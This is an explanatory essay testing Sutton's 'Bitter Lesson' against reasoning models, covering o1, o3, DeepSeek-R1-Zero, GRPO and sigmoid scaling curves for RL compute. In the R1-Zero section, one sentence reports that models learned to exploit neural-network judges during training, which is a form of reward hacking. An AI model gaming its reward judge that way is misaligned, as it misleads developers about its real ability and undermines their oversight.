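# Do reasoning models confirm Sutton's claim that search and learning scale with computation?

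## Sutton's claim and the models it is tested on

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the long run, general methods that use ever more computation beat methods built on researchers' own understanding of a problem. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, named the claim in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In the essay, he identified two methods, search and learning, that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

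In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that the model improved when it used more computation in training and when it used more on each answer. These results appear to show both learning and search scaling with computation. But OpenAI also trained the model in a new way, and it is not obvious whether the improvement came from the added computation or the new training method.

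### The argument of "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton starts from the exponential fall in the cost of each unit of computation. This is the broader trend behind Moore's law, which usually refers to the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. In an older set of slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, he gives a doubling time of 18 months for the computing power that $1,000 buys. At that rate, the same money buys four times as much computing power after three years and about a hundred times as much after ten.

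Sutton argues that most AI research assumes that the available computation is fixed. If it were, building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. The assumption fails because more computation becomes available slightly after a typical research project ends. Sutton grants that using human knowledge and using growing computation need not conflict, but says that in practice they do, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other and people grow attached to the approach they have invested in. Building in human knowledge also tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale up.

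He supports this with four cases. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by massive, deep search through possible moves. Researchers who had worked on the special structure of chess were dismayed, and objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people play. Go followed about twenty years later. Programmers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and Sutton judges that work irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search at scale. Go programs also needed to learn a value function, an estimate of how good a position is, which they did by playing against themselves.

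In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the sound units of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that took much more computation, and won. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on huge data sets, later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges, simple solid shapes or image features that researchers had designed. Sutton mentions that these networks still build in convolution, which runs the same small filter over every part of an image, and certain invariances. His claim therefore favors building in less human knowledge but allows for some.

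The mix of search and learning varies considerably from case to case. Deep Blue relied almost entirely on search, and Sutton notes that learning played no large role in it. The speech and vision systems succeeded through learning. Only Go combined the two, which makes it the nearest precedent for reasoning models. The older slides, which predate this combination, plot the strength of Go programs up to 2014 and extend the trend to forecast a computer world champion in 2025. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. The most likely reason the forecast was so far off is that it extrapolated from search alone, while AlphaGo combined search with deep learning. AlphaGo also used far more hardware than the programs on the chart, so it is hard to separate the effects of method and computation.

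Sutton draws a pattern from these histories. Researchers try to build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying. Later, progress flattens out, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back. A breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which scales computation through search and learning. He thinks the field should recognize the power of general methods that keep improving even when the available computation becomes very great. Search and learning are the two methods that he says "seem to scale arbitrarily in this way".

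This is a loose scientific claim. "Seem" shows that Sutton is interpreting history, "arbitrarily" is a very strong word, and he doesn't specify how much a given amount of computation should improve performance. He had been a little more exact in a talk in Toronto in October 2016. Its abstract, in the Fields Institute's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Belongs to Search and Learning*, describes cheaper computation as the longest trend in AI. Synced's *Research Talk Review* (2017), a summary of the talk, reports that he called a method scalable to the extent that its performance is proportional to the computation it gets. By that standard, he was unimpressed with both main forms of learning at the time. Supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labeled with the right answers, depended on people to supply the data, and he saw little scaling in reinforcement learning.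 In the abstract of a 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton still criticizes today's AI for depending on human data.

The essay does not formally define search or learning, but its examples make the meanings fairly clear. Search means using computation to generate and compare alternatives before choosing one. A chess program, for example, considers its possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, and on a faster machine it can look further ahead in the same time. Once it has moved, it can discard the calculation. Learning means using computation to change a system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in response to data or reward. These changes stay in the system, so every later use benefits from them.

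Sutton thinks learning resembles search because both can use a massive amount of computation. When computers get faster, programs that use either method can improve without new human insight about chess or phonemes. He also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that can find good approximations, and he adds that "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". On this view, learning is itself a search, through possible parameter settings instead of possible moves.

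### Language models in brief

A language model is a neural network, made of simple connected units arranged in layers. The strengths of the connections, called weights, are its parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous quantity of text. The result is called a base model. Whatever developers do to it afterwards is called post-training.

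Such a model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computation. A model that answers immediately therefore uses no more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one with an answer of the same length. A chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself before its answer, lets it use more. The model reads its earlier working as it writes each new line, so a longer chain gives it more computation to work with. Well before the first reasoning models, researchers had found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question was enough to make a model write out some intermediate steps. Inference-time compute is the computation used to answer a question after training is over. A longer chain of thought uses more of it, and so does asking the model the same question many times and choosing among the answers.

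Reinforcement learning is used in post-training. The model attempts a problem, something scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The verifier is whatever decides whether an answer is right, such as an answer key for a mathematics problem or a set of tests that the model's code must pass for a programming problem. Rewarding the model when a program or answer key confirms its result is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

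The method suits some questions much better than others. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, explained why in Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. A Sudoku puzzle is hard to solve but easy to check, so someone with enough time can try possibilities until one fits. A person who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan can't work it out by thinking longer, and couldn't check a guess either. Brown treats reasoning as whatever helps with problems like Sudoku.

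"Recipe" here means everything in training except the amount of compute: the algorithm, the data, the reward, the starting model and the settings.

### The first reasoning models

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, releasing a preview version that day and the full model in December. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), contains the two plots that started the argument about Sutton's claim. Both show accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Accuracy is measured as pass@1, the share of problems the model gets right with a single answer. (More generally, pass@k is the share for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.) In one plot, accuracy rises with the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning; in the other, it rises with the compute the model used for thinking at test time.

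The compute axes are logarithmic, so on a straight upward line each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. These returns are much weaker than the proportional returns Sutton spoke of in 2016. OpenAI did not disclose how much compute the plots cover.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, solved about 12% of the problems on the 2024 exams, while o1 solved 74% with one answer per problem. Majority voting, or sampling many answers and returning the most common one, raised o1's score to 83% with 64 samples. Picking from 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. More computation at inference helped GPT-4o very little. Voting over 64 samples raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, according to the appendix of OpenAI's announcement.

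Results in programming were similar. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on coding and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. It scored 213 points under the limit of 50 submissions per problem, and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, when allowed 10,000. The gains did not extend to every task, however. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some ordinary language tasks, which have no answer key.

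OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought and said little about its training, so outsiders had to guess how it worked. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), which tries to work out how to reproduce o1, treats the model's thinking as search. One reason it gives is that search is scalable, for which it cites Sutton. This may be a sensible guess about o1, but it isn't evidence for Sutton's claim because it partly relies on that claim.

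Much of the secrecy ended on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) released R1, which it described as on a par with o1, and let anyone download the weights. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also describes an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no human-written examples of reasoning in that stage and with simple rules as the verifier. During training, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting. Its responses also grew longer, although it was not rewarded for length. The responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added more training stages to produce R1.

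OpenAI previewed its next model, o3, in December 2024 and released a different version as a product on 16 April 2025. OpenAI (2025) said it had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. It reported that reinforcement learning showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining.

Newer models have replaced these, and OpenAI has withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that leading systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and match subject experts on PhD-level science questions. It reported that recent gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. As of late 2026, the successors of o1 and R1 work as agents that carry out long, multi-step software and research tasks with little supervision.

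These results seem to support Sutton, but François Chollet drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the preview of o3. He created ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test whether a system can adapt to unfamiliar tasks. GPT-4o had scored 5% on it. Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that the o3 preview scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times the compute. He accepted that more compute had helped, but wrote that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results" and concluded that further progress would come from new ideas. OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, so the scores are not a clean measure of its ability to adapt to new tasks.

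DeepSeek's costs also support Chollet's view. The company put R1's reasoning training at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The reasoning training added about 5% to the cost and produced a very large improvement in mathematics. But the $6 million also paid for computation, and the reasoning training built on the base model.

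Each of these comparisons changes both the amount of computation and the training method, so none can show which one caused the difference in results. Between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI changed the training method and also used more compute on each answer. Between o1 and o3, it increased the compute tenfold and also used reinforcement learning to teach the new model to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter.

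## What would count as support for the claim

To say that reasoning models confirm Sutton's claim is to rely on four premises:

1. The models' gains come from search or learning.
2. The gains keep growing as computation grows.
3. The gains do not rest on built-in human knowledge of how to reason.
4. Computation carries the gains, and the change of method alone would not have produced them.

Some of these could be true and others false. For example, a model might improve through learning for a while and then stop, or it might improve steadily but only because mathematicians had written thousands of example solutions for it.

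### Search or learning, growth and human knowledge

Reinforcement learning is learning by definition, so the remaining step is to show that it produced the gains. A developer could test this by comparing the same base model with and without reinforcement learning, giving both versions the same tools and the same number of tokens. Finding that most of the gain came from something else, such as access to a Python interpreter, would count against the premise. Whether a chain of thought is also a search is harder to settle, but the premise requires only search or learning, not both.

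Continued growth is harder to establish. No finite experiment can show that search and learning scale "arbitrarily" with computation, as Sutton put it. A realistic standard is that performance keeps rising over several tenfold increases in computation, and that small runs correctly predict the results of larger ones. If performance stopped improving despite more computation, that would count against the claim. The test has to be hard enough that scores don't flatten just because they are near 100%.

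Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to many training runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* and found that different training recipes levelled off at different ceilings. A plateau may therefore reflect the limits of one recipe rather than of learning in general. Sutton's defenders can use this to explain a plateau, but if getting past every plateau requires a new recipe, researchers' ideas matter more than his essay suggests.

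The obvious way to test how much human knowledge contributes is to remove it and measure how much of the gain remains. R1-Zero is a partial test, since DeepSeek used no human-written examples of reasoning in its reinforcement learning, but the base model had already learned from human-written text. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* points out that Sutton's essay is about researchers who put their own understanding into a system, which leaves a loophole for training data that other people produced. The post argues that people are the only possible source of high-quality text, so language models may owe their success to the scale of human data as well as to computation.

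Sutton's examples suggest a more lenient standard. He counted modern speech recognition as a success for general methods, and those systems learned from huge training sets. By that precedent, learning from human text is acceptable, but writing rules for how to reason is not. Step-by-step solutions that people write for training fall somewhere in between.

Sutton describes a pattern in which built-in knowledge helps early and hinders later, which allows a sharper test. If a set of human-written solutions added ten points to a model's score after a small training run but one point after a large one, that would fit his account. It would contradict his account if the gain grew with computation.

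### Two senses of "new recipe"

Whether gains come from computation or from a new method depends partly on what kind of method it is. The method may be a general one that lets a system use more computation, or it may be human content that developers put into the system, such as rules for solving problems or examples of good reasoning.

Sutton's argument requires the first kind. He writes that built-in knowledge of speech turned out to be a waste of time once massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Hidden Markov models and deep learning were two such means, and both were new methods when researchers adopted them. He opposes the second kind, "building in how we think we think". He wants systems that can make discoveries, and he thinks building in the discoveries people have already made only makes it harder to see how discovery works.

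Some changes clearly belong to the first kind. Khatri and colleagues found that doing the arithmetic in a model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the projected ceiling on the share of problems it solves from 52% to 61%. This changes the recipe but adds no information about how to solve a mathematics problem. Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that better model designs mattered in pretraining mainly for "making larger amounts of compute usable in the first place". As models and training runs get bigger, training becomes unstable and memory runs out, and much research goes into reducing these problems.

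A rule that rewards a model for restating each problem before solving it would belong to the second kind. Many real ingredients are harder to classify. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. That rule is general, since it would work for any subject with a verifier, but the problems came from a data set that people had put together.

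### Whether anything could count against it

If Sutton's claim allows for new methods, any success may seem to support it. Michael Nielsen, a writer on science and technology, raises a related problem in his notes on Sutton's essay. Sutton says that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, which Nielsen points out could mean in five years or in a hundred.

Nielsen also questions Sutton's first example, Deep Blue. It examined about 200 million chess positions per second, but it judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. One concerned the value of a rook behind a pawn that may be able to capture. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid. He guesses, admittedly without evidence, that the methods of AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess from the rules alone, would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. If Deep Blue counts as a victory for search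 despite its reliance on expert knowledge, a reasoning model full of human content could count as one too.

This is a good objection to the essay as a whole, because a prediction without a date can't be refuted by 2026. The narrower claim about reasoning models is easier to refute. Their gains could level off while many hard problems remain, however much computation developers add, or could disappear when developers remove the human-written reasoning. The models might still be very useful in either case, but they would no longer be evidence for Sutton. This reply works only if people decide in advance how much growth is enough and what counts as human content, since otherwise they can adjust both to fit the result.

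What counts as support also depends on how strong the claim is. The ICLR Blogposts essay distinguishes a soft reading, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, from a hard one, that "scale is all you need". The hard reading, unlike the soft one, implies that GPT-4o's recipe would have matched o1 if OpenAI had given it enough extra computation. Chollet denied claims of this kind.

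### Why credit is hard to divide

The cleanest way to separate computation from method is to try both recipes with both amounts of computation. Here are some made-up scores on a 100-point test:

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 20 | 35 |
| High compute | 28 | 70 |

The total improvement is 50 points, from 20 to 70. If we add the computation first, the score rises to 28, so computation accounts for 8 points and the new recipe for the remaining 42. If we change the recipe first, the score rises to 35, so the recipe accounts for 15 points and computation for 35. Both calculations are correct, but the recipe matters more in the first and computation matters more in the second.

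This is because the two changes interact. Computation alone adds 8 points and the recipe alone adds 15, which makes 23. The other 27 points appear only when both are present, so they can't be credited to either one alone. One common solution is to average each change's contribution over the possible orders of adding them, which gives computation 21.5 points and the recipe 28.5. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses this average, known as the Shapley value, to divide the credit for progress in pretraining. With two factors, it splits the interaction in half, which is a reasonable convention but adds no information about what caused the gains.

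For Sutton's claim, how the recipe and computation interact matters more than how the gain is divided between them. In the table, high compute adds 8 points with the old recipe and 35 with the new one, so the new recipe makes better use of computation. Suppose instead that the new recipe had scored 62 with low compute and the other three scores were the same. The recipe would then add 42 points at either level of compute, and computation would add only 8 with either recipe. That would be strong evidence that the method produced most of the gain. An outsider who sees only the old model's 20 and the new model's 70 can't tell these two cases apart.

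*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) fills in a grid of this kind with real data for SAT solvers, programs that try to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. It tested three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer, using 200 problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. The old solvers solved an average of 26.3% of the problems on the old computer and 40.0% on the new one. The new solvers averaged 46.8% and 95.5%. Newer hardware added about 14 points for the old solvers and 49 for the new ones, and 35 of the 69 points of total improvement came from the interaction between newer solvers and newer hardware.

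One likely cause is that programmers design software for the machines they have. The solver that did best on the new computer did worst of the three modern solvers on the old one, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware was partly responsible. The exact figures also depend on the problems, which Fichte and colleagues chose to be within reach of the old solvers but still challenging for the new ones.

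There is a partial comparison for chess too. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts Stockfish 8, a modern chess program, at an Elo rating of about 3,400, and still at about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 home computer. It estimates that the program would have matched Kasparov on a machine available in 1994, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer. So even in Sutton's first example, better methods could have replaced a great deal of computation.

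The choice of starting point also affects how much progress is credited to algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach an easy accuracy target in predicting text, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. A developer who only trains bigger transformers each year therefore appears to be making rapid progress in algorithms when measured against the LSTM, but no progress when measured against last year's transformer.

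### Why so few grids exist for frontier models

Cost is the most obvious reason. The study by Khatri and colleagues comes closest to a grid for reinforcement learning on reasoning, and it took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They report that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours on older chips. To fill in the cell for an old recipe with high compute at the frontier, a company would have to spend a frontier budget on a model it expects to be worse.

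It isn't always clear what that cell should contain. OpenAI could have spent o1's extra computation on a larger version of GPT-4o, on more text or on more samples per question, and each would probably have given a different score. Some old recipes also become unstable with more computation. Khatri and colleagues limited their first comparisons to about 4,000 GPU-hours because some of the designs failed this way beyond that point.

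A fair comparison would also require tuning the old method as carefully as the new one. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers long considered SGD, an older training algorithm, much worse than its successor Adam for transformers, until a 2025 study found only a very small gap with the right settings. Finding good settings for transformers took the field years, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might improve their LSTM results too.

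Small grids take less computation, but they can miss the interaction. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) distinguishes advances that help at every scale from those that help only with a lot of computation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Josephson and colleagues, 2025) tested some of each on a model with about 165 million parameters. Those that need a lot of computation did nothing or made the model slightly worse. Reasoning training may be another example. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that it would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 (2019). Size can't be the whole explanation, because Khatri and colleagues describe a recent project that got large gains from reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same number as the full GPT-2. The newer model's better pretraining probably made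 the difference.

Records of existing models can't easily replace the experiment. Ho and colleagues warn that developers have tended to introduce new algorithms and increase computation at the same time. Epoch AI points out that these records don't show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of the time.

Parker Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds that companies choose how much computation to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If companies with better algorithms also train on more data, a statistical analysis will attribute some of the algorithms' effect to the data. If they train on less because they are already ahead, the error is in the opposite direction. In his simulations, a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45% a year could be estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending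 on which of these happened.

Whitfill suggests looking for events that changed how much computation a company had without changing its algorithms. US export controls on advanced chips may not qualify. They limited what DeepSeek could buy, but the shortage may also have pushed the company to develop better algorithms, which Josephson credits for its strong results under those limits.

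## Reinforcement learning on reasoning and its returns to compute

DeepSeek reduced the resources it needed for training partly by using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it published in 2024 and later used for R1-Zero and R1. Many of the public experiments on how reasoning training scales with compute use GRPO or a close variant. These experiments bear on the first two premises, that the gains come from search or learning and that they keep growing with computation.

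### How GRPO works

GRPO repeats a short cycle. The model attempts a question several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A verifier scores each attempt, in the simplest case giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then compares each score with the others in the group to get an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

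Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts and gets 2 right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58. If 7 were right, each correct attempt would have an advantage of +0.38, and the wrong one would have −2.65. GRPO therefore weights an attempt more heavily when its outcome is rarer for that question. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including any mistakes in a chain of thought that reached the right answer.

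Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper, write the full quantity that training maximizes as:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

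The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over questions and attempts. The ratio $\rho_i$ compares the probability of attempt $i$ under the updated model with its probability under the model that wrote it. Making a good attempt more likely raises $\rho_i$ and the total, but only up to a limit set by $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ were 0.2, the total would stop rising once the attempt was 1.2 times as likely as before. The limit keeps one batch of attempts from changing the model too much.

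The last term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. DeepSeek used a small penalty, 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed R1-Zero's drift but didn't tie it to the base model.

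An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), normally trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This prediction is hard because a model that revises its reasoning may later reject what it has written so far. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares the two algorithms on mathematics problems with a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting, but nearly matched GRPO after DeepSeek tuned that setting. GRPO's main benefit is probably that it takes less computation and is easier to run.

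This kind of training uses both of Sutton's methods. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes it as a search process coupled to learning, in which the sampled attempts explore possible lines of reasoning and the weight updates turn the feedback into lasting changes.

The model can learn from a question only if its search finds a correct answer. If all the attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if they all succeed. For a problem that the model solves 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. The other 98.4% of groups use just as much computation but teach the model nothing. By contrast, if a model solved every problem 15.6% of the time, which was R1-Zero's average on the AIME before training, about 93% of groups would contain a success. The returns to reinforcement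 learning therefore depend heavily on how good the base model already is.

Sampling a larger group of attempts per problem helps with hard problems. A model that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts has about a 40% chance of at least one success in a group of 512. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a budget between attempts per problem, problems per batch and training steps. They tried between 8 and 2,048 attempts per problem on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best number of attempts rose with the budget, then levelled off at around 512, or at a lower number on hard problems. With larger groups, the model found rare successes on problems it almost never solved, while on easier problems it mostly became more reliable at what it could already do.

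### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the cleanest public case because DeepSeek went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The starting model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek instructed the model to write its reasoning and then its answer in separate marked sections, but gave no advice on how to reason.

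Guo and colleagues gave equal weight to two rewards, one for accuracy and one for using the required format. A program checked accuracy with an answer key or a set of tests. The team chose not to use a neural network as the judge because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale training.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and accuracy improved most on harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, according to the paper's supplement. On the easiest three levels, accuracy quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there.

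This is strong evidence that learning produced the gains, since the same base model scored much lower before the training. But R1-Zero also learned to write much longer answers, and some of its improvement comes from the extra computation it uses on each one. Its use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after about step 8,000.

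At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The change let the model use more computation without adding any knowledge of mathematics. But because the settings changed partway through, the training curve doesn't show what more compute would have done under fixed settings.

The run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, about two-thirds of the $294,000 it gave for all of R1's reasoning training. Khatri and colleagues estimate that the run used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining.

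Guo and colleagues conclude that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation for reinforcement learning, and that large-scale human annotation isn't necessary. Only one of those three ingredients is computation. They also credit the base model, whose pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, with the ability to produce plausible solutions for the training to select from. (Whether the training also gave it new abilities is a separate dispute.)

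### A curve for the returns

The study by Khatri and colleagues is the most thorough public attempt to find out what another tenfold increase in compute would do, which a single run can't show. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model briefly on examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They added compute by going through the same problems more times. Every 100 steps, they had the model attempt 1,000 other problems 16 times each and recorded the average pass rate.

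After an early phase that they left out, the pass rate followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $R_C$ is the pass rate after compute $C$. $A$ is the ceiling the pass rate would approach with unlimited training. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and the exponent $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

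With an exponent of 2, the model has 50% of the possible gain at the midpoint compute, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 98.5% at eight times. If its pass rate started at 20% and had a ceiling of 60%, it would be 40%, 52%, 58% and 59% at those points. At a quarter of the midpoint compute, the model would have only 6% of the gain, so about 88% of the improvement happens within a sixteenfold range of compute. An exponent of 2 is realistic, since Khatri and colleagues estimated 1.7 for their longest run and 2.01 for their best recipe in shorter runs.

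The middle of this curve looks almost straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI's plots for o1 could therefore show the middle of a similar curve, so their straightness isn't evidence that the gains continue indefinitely.

The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the first 50,000 and forecast the rest, and the pass rate followed the forecast closely. They did the same for Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, fitting the first 16,000 hours and forecasting up to 45,000. They also tried a power law, the usual curve for pretraining. It predicted a ceiling of 100% for the longest run, or 74% when they left out more of the early data. The sigmoid predicted 64.5% in both cases, and the model levelled off near 65%.

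These forecasts meet part of the standard for continued growth, since early results predicted later ones. But they cover only twofold and roughly threefold increases in compute, far short of several tenfold increases. They also correctly predicted that the gains would run out.

Khatri and colleagues compared their recipe, ScaleRL, with several others, including DeepSeek's version of GRPO and a recipe from the Chinese company MiniMax. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 61%. Some methods that looked better at first did worse with more compute, and the paper presents this finding under the heading "Embracing the Bitter Lesson". Training with small batches brought faster gains early on but leveled off lower. Raising the maximum output from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling. Llama-4 Scout had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and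 overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that the smaller model used.

The effect of numerical precision is harder to interpret. In these experiments, one program generates the attempts and another calculates the weight updates. Rounding differences make the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which distorts the ratio $\rho$ in the training objective. Higher precision in the final layer reduces this mismatch, which is why it raised the ceiling by nine points in an early version of the recipe. That is a large effect, given that three repeats of the ScaleRL recipe suggested a margin of error of about two points.

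Removing the same fix from the finished recipe, however, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the fix still helped Llama-4 Scout. This was one of a series of leave-one-out experiments, which undid one design choice at a time and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most runs reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they got there. For instance, going back to an older loss function (the formula that training optimizes) lowered the exponent from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stayed the same, the model would need about 16% more compute to get 90% of the possible gain.

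The most likely explanation is that several parts of the recipe protect against the same instabilities, so removing any one of them does little harm. How much a single change matters therefore depends on what else is in the recipe, just as the value of a recipe depends on the amount of compute. For Sutton's claim, a reasonable summary is that training needs a sound recipe before it benefits from more computation, but no single part of this recipe was indispensable.

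### Whether a ceiling contradicts "scale arbitrarily"

Pass rates can't exceed 100%, so every curve of this kind has to flatten eventually, which doesn't by itself contradict Sutton. If the ceiling were 100%, the sigmoid would fit his claim very well, because with an exponent of 2 each further doubling of compute would eventually cut the failure rate by almost a factor of four. But even with ScaleRL, the estimated ceiling for the 8-billion-parameter model was only 61% to 65%. At that ceiling, more than a third of the model's attempts would still fail however long training continued.

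This shows that training one model with one recipe on one set of problems doesn't scale indefinitely. Sutton's claim is about learning as a general method, which can also use larger models and new experience. Cheng and colleagues argue that we should expect saturation when the base model and the problems stay fixed. They compare it to supervised learning, where making the model larger eventually stops helping without more data. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) offers a mechanistic account of the saturation, using a simplified mathematical model of GRPO training.

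There is some direct evidence that training on more problems raises the performance a model can reach. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained a model to operate a computer using 1,400, 3,000 or 12,000 tasks, with the same starting model and settings each time. All three runs improved on a starting score of 53%, and those with more tasks stayed ahead throughout training. Whether this supports Sutton's claim depends on where the tasks come from. If people have to write and check each one, human effort limits the gains, but if programs can generate the tasks and their verifiers, developers can use more computation to get more of them.

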